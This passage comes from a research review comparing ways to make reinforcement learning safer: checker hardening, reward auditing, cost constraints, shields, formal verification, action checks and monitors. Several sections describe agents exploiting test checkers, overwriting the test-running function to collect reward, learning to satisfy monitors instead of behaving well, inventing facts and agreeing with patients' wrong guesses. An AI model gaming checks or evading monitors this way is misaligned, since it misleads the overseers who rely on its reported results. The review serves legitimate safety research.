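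Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash, then attacked the repaired checkers with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacks' success rate fell from 76% to 0% on KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors, and from 39% to 17% on 77 Terminal Bench tasks. All the KernelBench tasks use the same checker, so one thorough repair protects them all.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, added a step before the loop that moves the checker into a separate environment, which receives only a specified list of the agent's output files. They also made it harder for a bad repair to get through. A reviewer looks for weakened checks, known good solutions must still pass, and a solver that hasn't seen those solutions must also succeed. The table shows how often attacks by Claude Opus 5 succeeded on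 102 Terminal Bench tasks. A weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, made the repairs.

| | Original checker | After separation | After up to 15 rounds of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest attempts accepted** | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| **Attacks without hints** | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| **Attacks with hints from published exploits** | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| **Attacks with access to the checker's code** | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

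Both steps helped, but an attacker that could read the code still succeeded more than half the time. Repeated repair also worked better than a single repair based on many attacks. With the same safeguards for honest solutions, the single repair left that attacker with an 83.3% success rate. Without any safeguards, repeated repair blocked slightly more attacks, but the checker accepted only 71.2% of honest attempts.

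Without hints, Claude Opus 5 could initially exploit 295 tasks across three sets. After the repairs, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them, or 68%. Some of the 201 are probably still exploitable, since an attack that works 30% of the time has a 34% chance of failing three times in a row. Of the tasks it could initially exploit, Opus 5 still exploited none of the 53 from KernelBench, 18% of those from Terminal Bench and half of the 155 from SETA, a large collection of automatically generated tasks.

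Zeng and colleagues haven't yet trained an agent on the repaired tasks. Like the adversary in the tests with the lower rates, an agent in training usually can't read the checker's code. But it gets many more than three attempts, and training reinforces whatever succeeds. Even an exploit found once in a thousand attempts could become common, especially if it works on many tasks.

### Whether an auditor only creates a new reward to exploit

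Once an auditor's output affects the reward, the agent is maximizing a reward that depends on both the reward model and the auditor, so it gains from any mistake they both make. The same is true of a monitor whose alarms reduce the reward. Training the auditor alongside the agent doesn't fully solve the problem. The agent can easily get a new verdict on everything it writes, but the auditor learns what the developers want from a limited number of labeled examples, and more computation doesn't produce more of them.

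Moya and colleagues' theorem supports this objection. A checker combined with a fixed auditor is another fixed checker, so its verdicts can't reveal errors that both the original checker and the auditor accept. KataGo's defenders met a similar problem when versions of the program that beat every earlier adversary still lost to new ones.

The auditor can still make a large practical difference. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct and another 10% are wrong but accepted, so a third of the accepted answers are wrong. An auditor that catches nine in ten of these errors and passes every correct answer reduces the wrong share of accepted answers to about 5%. In Moya and colleagues' simulation, correctness kept rising when this share started at 10%, but eventually fell when it started at 30%. An imperfect auditor may therefore prevent reward hacking throughout a training run, even though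 it would fail against unlimited optimization.

A stronger response is to keep correcting the reward against ground truth while the agent trains. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) call this reality-settled reward. A learned model predicts whether each output is good, and the agent trains on that prediction. Real outcomes later settle some of these predictions, for instance when someone runs a program the agent wrote, and the learned model retrains on the results.

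Reddy and Karmakar first showed the problem without training an agent. The task was to find a hidden program made of four arithmetic steps. The true reward was the share of eight test inputs on which a candidate program gave the right output. A learned checker, fitted to 1,000 labeled programs, predicted this share from a program's steps without running it. When they picked the best of 2,048 candidates by running them all, the average true reward was 0.83. When they picked by the checker's predictions instead, the true reward peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, although the predicted reward kept rising. A random program scored 0.08, so with 2,048 candidates, using the checker was barely better than picking at random.

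In a larger version with about 10 billion possible programs, they repeatedly ran the candidates that the checker rated highest and retrained the checker on the results. This reduced the gap between its scores and the true reward from about 0.27 to about zero, even when an adversary took the retraining into account. Labels for the candidates that the checker favored were about ten times as useful as labels for random ones, because they showed where it was overrating programs.

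Reddy and Karmakar then tested the idea in reinforcement learning. With a fixed reward model, the predicted reward rose while the true reward, measured by running the agent's programs, fell by 90%. When they retrained the same reward model on a 10% stream of settled results, the true reward ended up six times as high as with the fixed one. A third run, which retrained the reward model equally often on labels from a language model judge, did worse than the run with settled results. This shows that the benefit came from the ground truth as well as from the updating.

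The correction limited the damage but didn't prevent it, since six times the remaining 10% is only 60% of the level from which the uncorrected run had fallen. An alarm meant to detect when the reward model drifted from the truth also failed its first test. The experiment supports the claim that repeated correction changes the outcome, but it is only one experiment, and it used programs, where ground truth is easy enough to obtain that it could set the reward directly.

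Partial correction is more useful when ground truth is available but slow or expensive to obtain. Suppose developers audit a random 1,000 of every 10,000 outputs, and one output in 1,000 contains a new kind of accepted error. They will find about one example, which is easy to overlook. If training spreads the error to one output in ten, they will find about 100 in the next audit. Random audits are better at stopping an exploit from becoming common than at catching it early. Late detection may be acceptable when the exploit produces bad summaries, but not when an agent's first exploit could do serious harm.

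The method also depends on a later event that establishes whether an output was good, such as a test run for code or the actual outcome for a forecast. An essay or a policy recommendation may never have such an event, in which case developers would have to retrain the reward model on another judge's opinions, as in the run that did worse.

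## Comparison with other ways of making reinforcement learning safer

Correcting the reward after an audit is too late if an agent's first serious mistake does lasting harm. In most alternatives to an adversary, engineers specify beforehand what the agent must not do. Training can then keep the harm below a limit, or a separate program can block the forbidden actions. Some of these methods give firmer guarantees than an adversary does, but only about the harms the engineers specified.

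### Limiting the average cost

Constrained reinforcement learning gives the agent a cost as well as a reward, for instance a cost of 1 for every step in which a robot touches a hazard. The agent maximizes its expected return $J_R$ while keeping its expected cost per episode $J_C$ within a budget $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

Many algorithms replace this problem with its Lagrangian, which attaches a price $\lambda$ to the cost:

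$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \big[J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big]$$

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training alternates between improving the policy under the current penalty weight and adjusting that weight, which tends to rise while the policy exceeds its cost limit and fall while it is below the limit. This resembles training against an adversary, but the adversary is a single number. Adjusting it can penalize a known cost more heavily but can't reveal a new one.

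Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route that earns 10 or a slow one that earns 6. The slow route has no cost. The fast route has a cost of 100 on the 10% of trips when the robot hits something and no cost otherwise, so its average cost is 10. With a budget of 25 for the average cost, the robot takes the fast route every time. With a budget of 5, it takes the fast route on half its trips, and the penalty per unit of cost is 0.4, which makes both routes worth 6. This halves the collision rate but doesn't make each collision less severe. The same budget would also permit a disaster with a cost of 5,000 on one trip in 1,000.

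Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured this problem in simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25. They ran each trained agent for 100 episodes and averaged the cost of the ten worst. For the fast route, this average would be about 100. The table shows the task on which they evaluated all five algorithms.

| Algorithm | Average return | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% |
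|---|---|---|---|
| **SAC-Lagrangian** | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| **TRPO-Lagrangian** | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| **FOCOPS** | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| **PPO-Lagrangian** | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| **CPO** | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Only CPO kept its average cost within the budget. The other four algorithms exceeded this limit, although they were designed to enforce it. CPO earned very little reward, and its worst episodes still cost more than five times the budget. Across three tasks, the worst 10% of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget, although each figure comes from only one to four training runs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that an agent may break the limit during training, while the penalty for cost is still adjusting.

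On the task in the table, Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter constraint, including one that showed the agent how much of its budget remained. With each, the return fell towards zero before the worst episodes came within the budget. But on two simulated running tasks, several methods brought the worst episodes within the budget while keeping a good return, including an ordinary Lagrangian with a lower internal budget. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this works only if the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding, and that otherwise a heavier penalty on cost mostly teaches it to stop doing the task.

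*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) instead limits how often the cost may exceed a threshold. A rule that at most 5% of trips may cost more than 25 would prevent the delivery robot from always taking the fast route, whatever the average cost, but it would not limit how much those 5% could cost. All these methods also depend on someone having defined the right cost. If nobody has assigned a cost to scratching floors, the robot can scratch every floor and stay within any budget. WSAC's adversarial cost estimator has the same limitation.

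### Blocking actions with a shield

A shield checks each action just before the agent takes it. Engineers supply a model of the environment that gives the probability of each next state after every action, and they mark some states as bad. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical shield, which lets an action through only if the agent is certain to end up in a state from which it can still avoid every bad state. Otherwise the shield substitutes an action that meets this condition.

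A shield's guarantee doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so it covers even an untrained agent that acts at random. Constrained learning offers no such protection early in training. However, the guarantee depends on the shield's model of the environment. If the model leaves out brake failure, the shield will let a robot drive at speeds that are safe only when its brakes work.

In small environments, software can build the shield automatically. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model from a grid-world game, calculates the risk of every action in every state, and removes the unsafe actions from the agent's choices. In one game, an opponent tries to catch the agent, and the tool calculates the risk assuming the opponent plays as well as it can. A small grid has few enough states that the tool can do this directly without training an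 opponent, whereas Pinto and colleagues trained one.

Classical shields block any action that might eventually lead to a bad state, however unlikely, so they become impractical when almost every action carries some risk. A common alternative permits actions whose risk is close to that of the safest action available. Heck and colleagues point out that this gives no overall guarantee, since small risks add up. If each permitted action carries a 1% risk of failure, an agent that takes 100 of them has a 63% chance of failing at least once.

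They also prove that no shield can enforce a limit on overall risk without interfering with some policies that already respect it. Suppose a robot starts each day on one of two floors, with equal probability. Each floor has a shortcut with a 10% risk of collision, and the limit is 5% a day. A robot that takes the shortcut on only one of the floors meets the limit, because it starts there on half of all days. A robot that takes the shortcut on whichever floor it starts on has a daily risk of 10%. The shield observes the robot on only one floor each day, so it can't determine what the robot would have done on the other. Permitting both shortcuts therefore lets the riskier robot exceed the limit, while blocking either one interferes with a robot that meets it.

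A pessimistic shield assumes that the robot would take the shortcut on the floor hidden from the shield. This is safe, but in Heck and colleagues' experiments such shields permitted only the actions that classical shields permit. Their optimistic shields blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions and gave a weaker guarantee. Their preferred solution picks one of the acceptable policies, such as using only the first floor's shortcut, and then permits as much other behavior as the limit allows. They build these shields step by step from recorded behavior, and a permissive shield may need many records.

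The need for a model of the environment is the main obstacle to using shields outside small simulations. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds shields from a learned model and accounts for the uncertainty in that model. *ProSh* (2025) shields the agent using a learned estimate of future cost instead of a full model. Its guarantee covers only expected cost and depends on the accuracy of that estimate, so it is closer to the guarantee of constrained learning than to that of a classical shield.

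### Proving a property for a whole region of inputs

Formal verification can establish what a trained network does without running it on one input at a time. Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, write the general form of such a claim as

$$x\in\mathcal{X}\ \Rightarrow\ f(x)\in\mathcal{Y}$$

where $f$ is the network, $\mathcal{X}$ is a region of inputs and $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of acceptable outputs. For a robot, $\mathcal{X}$ might be every sensor reading with an obstacle directly ahead, and $\mathcal{Y}$ every action except driving forward.

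One method passes a whole range of inputs through the network at once. Suppose a network receives the distance $x$ to the nearest obstacle, between 0 and 1, and sets the robot's speed to $\max(0,2x)-\max(0,x)$. Engineers want to prove that the speed never exceeds 1.6. Over the full range of inputs, the first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the method can only bound the speed between −1 and 2. These bounds are too loose because the first term can't be at its highest while the second is at its lowest. Splitting the range at 0.5 lowers the upper bound to 1 for $x$ up to 0.5 and to 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 for larger $x$. Both are below 1.6, which proves the claim.

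Real networks may need a huge number of splits. Exact methods have a similar problem because they must consider two cases for each neuron of the common type that outputs either zero or its input. With 64 such neurons, there can be up to $2^{64}$ combinations, or about 18 billion billion. Landers and Doryab explain that reinforcement learning makes this harder because an agent runs its network at every step and each action affects the next input, whereas an image classifier runs its network once per image.

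*Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) compared verification with random testing on a small navigation task. The agent moves across a grid towards a target, and sensors detect obstacles in the four neighboring cells. Its reading of its own position is slightly noisy. The required property was that the agent never moves towards a detected obstacle.

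Corsi and colleagues tested 25 agents, five versions from each of five training runs. Each agent took about 120,000 potentially dangerous actions without a collision, but the verifier found violations in all 25 agents. On average, the violations covered between 0.05% and 0.09% of the inputs, depending on the training run. When the researchers started the agents close to the violations, the collision rate rose from zero to between 1.1% and 2.1%.

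If the random tests had covered the inputs evenly, even a rate of 0.05% would have produced about 60 collisions. The agents had none, so they must rarely encounter the dangerous inputs in ordinary use. That makes the violations less alarming for a robot in familiar surroundings, but they would matter if the surroundings changed or an attacker could choose where the robot starts.

Results were similar for a simulated wheeled robot with 15 distance readings. It collided in 1% to 2% of ordinary runs and in 17% to 23% of runs that started near violations. Starting points that were dangerous for one trained robot weren't especially dangerous for others, so engineers have to verify each agent separately. In the grid task, the unsafe regions also moved noticeably within 20 training updates. Corsi and colleagues conclude that retraining an agent on its violations may just move the violations elsewhere,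 much as KataGo's defenders found with each new attack.

These networks had between two and six hidden layers, with at most 256 neurons in each. Larger networks tended to have more violations and be harder to verify. Language models are far larger, so researchers mostly try to verify their plans instead of their weights. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives a formal safety guarantee for a language model agent's whole task. The first difficulty is stating the requirement formally. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. If a safety rule is mistranslated, a correct proof that the agent follows it could make an unsafe agent look safe.

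### Checking a language model agent's actions

Some requirements are easy to state exactly. For example, a command must name a program that exists. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested checks for such requirements on 9,930 commands for 482 programs. The checks confirm that the command has valid syntax, the program is installed, and its documentation lists the options used. They took a median of 2.55 milliseconds per command and needed no second language model.

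| Checks | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Syntax and program** | 50.0% | 0% |
| **Syntax, program and options** | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| **The same, but ignoring the most ambiguous options** | 95.8% | 7.0% |

All the false alarms came from real options that the software failed to extract from the documentation. Four fifths of the commands in the test were invalid, a much higher share than a competent agent is likely to produce. If only 2% were invalid, 1,000 commands would produce about 19 correct alarms and, at the 7% false-alarm rate, 69 false ones. Althoubi therefore recommends blocking a command only if its syntax or program name is wrong, and warning about a doubtful option.

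File edits can fail without an error message. If an agent asks to replace lines 40 to 52 and someone has meanwhile added a line at the top of the file, the edit overwrites the wrong text. In Althoubi's tests, a shift of one line led to the wrong edit in 99.1% of cases. Edits that quoted the text to be replaced either found an exact match or failed visibly. An editing program that refuses doubtful matches made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it completed only 51% of the edits to files that had changed in the meantime, compared with 98% for a program that accepts approximate matches.

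Althoubi assumes an agent that makes mistakes but does not try to get around the check. The check covers only whether an action is valid, so a correctly written command that deletes the wrong customer's records would pass. The errors in the tests were artificial. Althoubi also tried 42 commands and 9 edits from a language model, but all of them were valid, so the detection rate for real mistakes is unknown.

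Blocking a bad action doesn't complete the task. Sah (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, added checks against company rules to two language model agents that handled airline and retail customers. The checks stopped up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks within the rules. After a block, they recovered in 21% of cases at best and almost never in the harder retail tasks. A classical shield can substitute a safe action from its model, whereas these agents had to find an alternative themselves. Dantas and colleagues consider Sah's result the most important finding in their review, but note that it comes from one study and needs replication.

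### Training interventions against reward hacking

Developers can also try to keep an agent from learning to reward hack. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) extended a benchmark they first published in December 2025. In it, Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, learns to solve difficult programming problems. A flaw in the setup lets the model replace the function that runs the tests, so it can collect the reward without solving the problem.

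The first version of the benchmark compared three interventions. Two use a monitor, a program or model that flags suspected reward hacking. The penalty method subtracts reward from flagged outputs, and screening excludes them from training. The third, inoculation prompting, instructs the model to hack the reward during training and drops the instruction afterwards. This is meant to make the model link reward hacking to the instruction and behave properly without it.

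Without intervention, models learned the exploit within about 100 training steps in every run, and the trained models used it in about 79% of answers. A perfect monitor reduced this rate to about 0% when used for penalties and 0.9% when used for screening. The monitored models also became slightly better at programming than a model trained without the flaw. These results show what an ideal monitor could achieve, but developers rarely have one.

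Less accurate monitors gave mixed results over three runs each. Penalties from a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy failed in one run, and the average hacking rate was 15%. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was only 80% accurate during training, yet none of the runs that used it for penalties learned the exploit. One of the runs that used it for screening did. A language model judge was right only about half the time. Penalties based on its judgments still offered some protection, but two of its three screening runs learned the exploit, and both uses of the judge made the model worse at programming. Inoculation prompting had the most varied results, as some runs rarely used the exploit afterwards while others learned it almost completely.

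Three runs are too few to establish that an intervention is reliable. Even if all three succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Ten successes out of ten would lower that limit to 26%. In the 2026 version, Wong and colleagues ran each setup ten times and trained for twice as long. This time, simple penalties from a probe or a judge failed in most runs.

The probe's training data probably explains part of the change. The first probe was trained on examples of this exact exploit, while the standard probe in the second version was trained on other datasets. Wong and colleagues already knew which exploit to look for, so they could train another probe on outputs from three runs that had learned it. This probe suppressed hacking again, even in new runs.

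The size of the rewards matters too. A correct program earns 3.5, an incorrect one that compiles earns 0.5, and the penalty is 3. If the monitor catches 90% of exploits and wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, the average rewards are

$$\text{exploit: }3.5-0.9\times3=0.8,\qquad \text{honest attempt: }0.5+3p-0.1\times3$$

where $p$ is the share of problems that the model can solve. At 35%, a typical level when hacking begins, an honest attempt earns 1.25 and is clearly better. At 20%, the model's level at the start of training, it earns 0.8 and the two are equal. With an easier set of problems, of which the model could solve 49% at the start, an honest attempt would earn 1.67. This fits another result in the study. Without a monitor, all runs on the hard problems learned the exploit, compared with 60% on the easier set.

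Training against a monitor can teach a model to satisfy the monitor instead of behaving well, so a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to its usefulness. Simulated monitors that made random errors did at least as well as real monitors of similar or greater accuracy. Four language model judges scored about the same before training, but the more capable ones tended to work better during it.

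Wong and colleagues then combined several improvements and tested them on two other tasks. They used easier problems, set the monitor to flag more outputs, and either switched to a stronger judge or replaced the probe's penalties with screening. In medical conversations, where the model learned to agree with patients' wrong guesses, hacking fell by 22 to 23 percentage points, back to the level of a model trained without the flaw, and accuracy barely changed. In biographies, where the model learned to invent facts, the improved judge reduced hacking by 86 points but the probe by only 9. They stress that no method eliminated reward hacking without some loss of performance.

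The interventions rank somewhat differently in other experiments. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), penalties and inoculation prompting both reduced hacking to below 20%. Prompting worked faster, but penalties harmed performance on the real task less. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), using a simple probe to adjust the reward kept hacking near zero in all three runs, while adding the probe's output directly to the training loss eventually failed. The success of the reward adjustment seems to contradict the ten-run result of Wong and colleagues, but the tasks and probes were different, and success in only three runs could easily be luck.

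A monitor that works may stop working as the model improves. *The Verification Horizon*, a study of rewards for programming agents, concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as an agent becomes more capable.

### The methods side by side

The first six rows of the table cover the alternatives and the last six the adversarial methods.

| Method | What developers must specify | Guarantee | Unforeseen faults it can find | When it acts | Main cost |
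|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Constrained learning** | A cost and a limit | At best, average cost within the limit | None outside the chosen cost | Training | Lower reward |
| **Shield** | A model of the environment and its bad states | Safety within the model | Unexpected routes to a listed bad state | Before each action | Building the model; blocking some useful actions |
| **Formal verification** | A property and a region of inputs | Proof for the whole region, if it succeeds | Unexpected inputs that break the property | After training | Computation that grows steeply with network size |
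| **Pre-action checks** | Rules for valid actions | Only that actions obey the exact rules | None outside the rules | Before each action | Milliseconds; false alarms |
| **Monitor with penalties or screening** | A description or examples of bad behavior | None | Those similar to the examples or description | Training | Running the monitor; some lost performance |
| **Inoculation prompting** | An instruction that brings out the behavior | None | Few | Training | Some lost performance; results vary widely |
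| **Search for failures** | A simulator and a definition of failure | None, though weighted tests can estimate the failure rate | Unexpected situations that cause a defined failure | Testing, or between rounds of training | Many simulated episodes |
| **Opponent that learns** | What the opponent may do | None in practice | New tactics within its allowed moves | Training | Training a second policy; possible overcaution |
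| **Pessimistic value estimator** | Records with rewards | Under strong assumptions, average return no worse than the recorded policy's | None that the recorded reward misses | Training | Passing over good but unfamiliar actions |
| **Critic with a separate check** | A reliable checker | None for faults the critic misses | Specific errors that nobody listed | Training | A second model and the checks |
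| **Debate** | A judge and rules for the debate | Only in theory | Errors that the critic can explain to the judge | Training | A critic and a judge for each answer |
| **Reward auditing and checker repair** | Examples of good outputs, or a way to confirm honest solutions | None | New ways to earn undeserved reward | Before and during training | Repeated attacks; some ground truth |

Firm guarantees generally require a precise description of the danger. A shield can rule out collisions only because its model includes them. A critic can look for errors in a biography without a list of possible errors, but it can't guarantee that the biography has none. Formal verification comes closest to combining these advantages, because it can find unexpected inputs that violate a property or prove that none exist. However, someone must first state the property, and so far the method works mainly for small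 networks.

### Which comparisons rest on a shared experiment

Few of these methods have been compared on the same task. Wong and colleagues compared penalties with screening on the same problems, and Corsi and colleagues ran random tests and formal verification on the same agents. Among the adversarial methods, reward auditing outperformed a KL penalty and a retrained reward model in one experiment. In another, debate did better than a judge alone but worse than training on known answers. WSAC, which combines an adversary with a cost limit, outperformed other safe offline methods on four simulated tasks.

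None of these experiments compares an adversary with a shield or a formal proof. The view that a shield is safer than adversarial training therefore rests on each method's guarantees and on whether its assumptions hold, not on measured accident rates. Success rates from different tasks can also mislead. Althoubi's checks caught 95.8% of invalid commands, whereas ATGen's test writer exposed 37.0% of faulty programs. A misspelled option is much easier to detect than a subtle error in a program that runs, so the higher rate doesn't mean the checks are better at finding faults in general. Althoubi's checks would probably find almost nothing in ATGen's faulty programs, since a program can have a hidden error and still start with a valid command.

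### Combining the methods

Many of these methods act at different stages, so developers can combine several. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) trains a robot under a limit on how unsafe its worst episodes can be, then uses formal verification to check the finished policy. Developers could run an adversarial search between these steps, because it finds common failures with much less computation than a proof. A shield, the kind of safeguard Müller and colleagues recommend for their ships, could then block any remaining dangerous actions.

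An adversary could also test the assumptions of the other methods. For a shield, engineers could adapt the differential version of adaptive stress testing. They would run the shield's simple model alongside a detailed simulator and reward the adversary for finding actions that are safe in the model but cause a crash in the simulator. For constrained learning, the adversary could look for episodes that have a low recorded cost but that human reviewers consider harmful.

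For language model agents, Althoubi suggests using pre-action checks as a first layer and leaving questions of meaning to tests or a second model. The checks are fast enough to run on every command, so a slower critic needs to examine only the commands that pass. Reward auditing could similarly be combined with probes. Wong and colleagues' probe worked when it had learned from examples of the exploit, and where these are lacking, an adversary trained to earn undeserved reward can produce them before the main training run starts. How much this helps would depend on whether the adversary finds the same exploits that the agent later finds.

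Some combinations of these methods can hide problems. If a shield is active throughout training, the agent never experiences the consequences of the blocked actions and may not learn to avoid them, so the agent could be dangerous if the shield fails. Engineers would learn more by running the adversary twice in simulation, once with the shield on and once with it off. The first run tests whether the whole system is safe, and comparing it with the second shows how much its safety depends on the shield.
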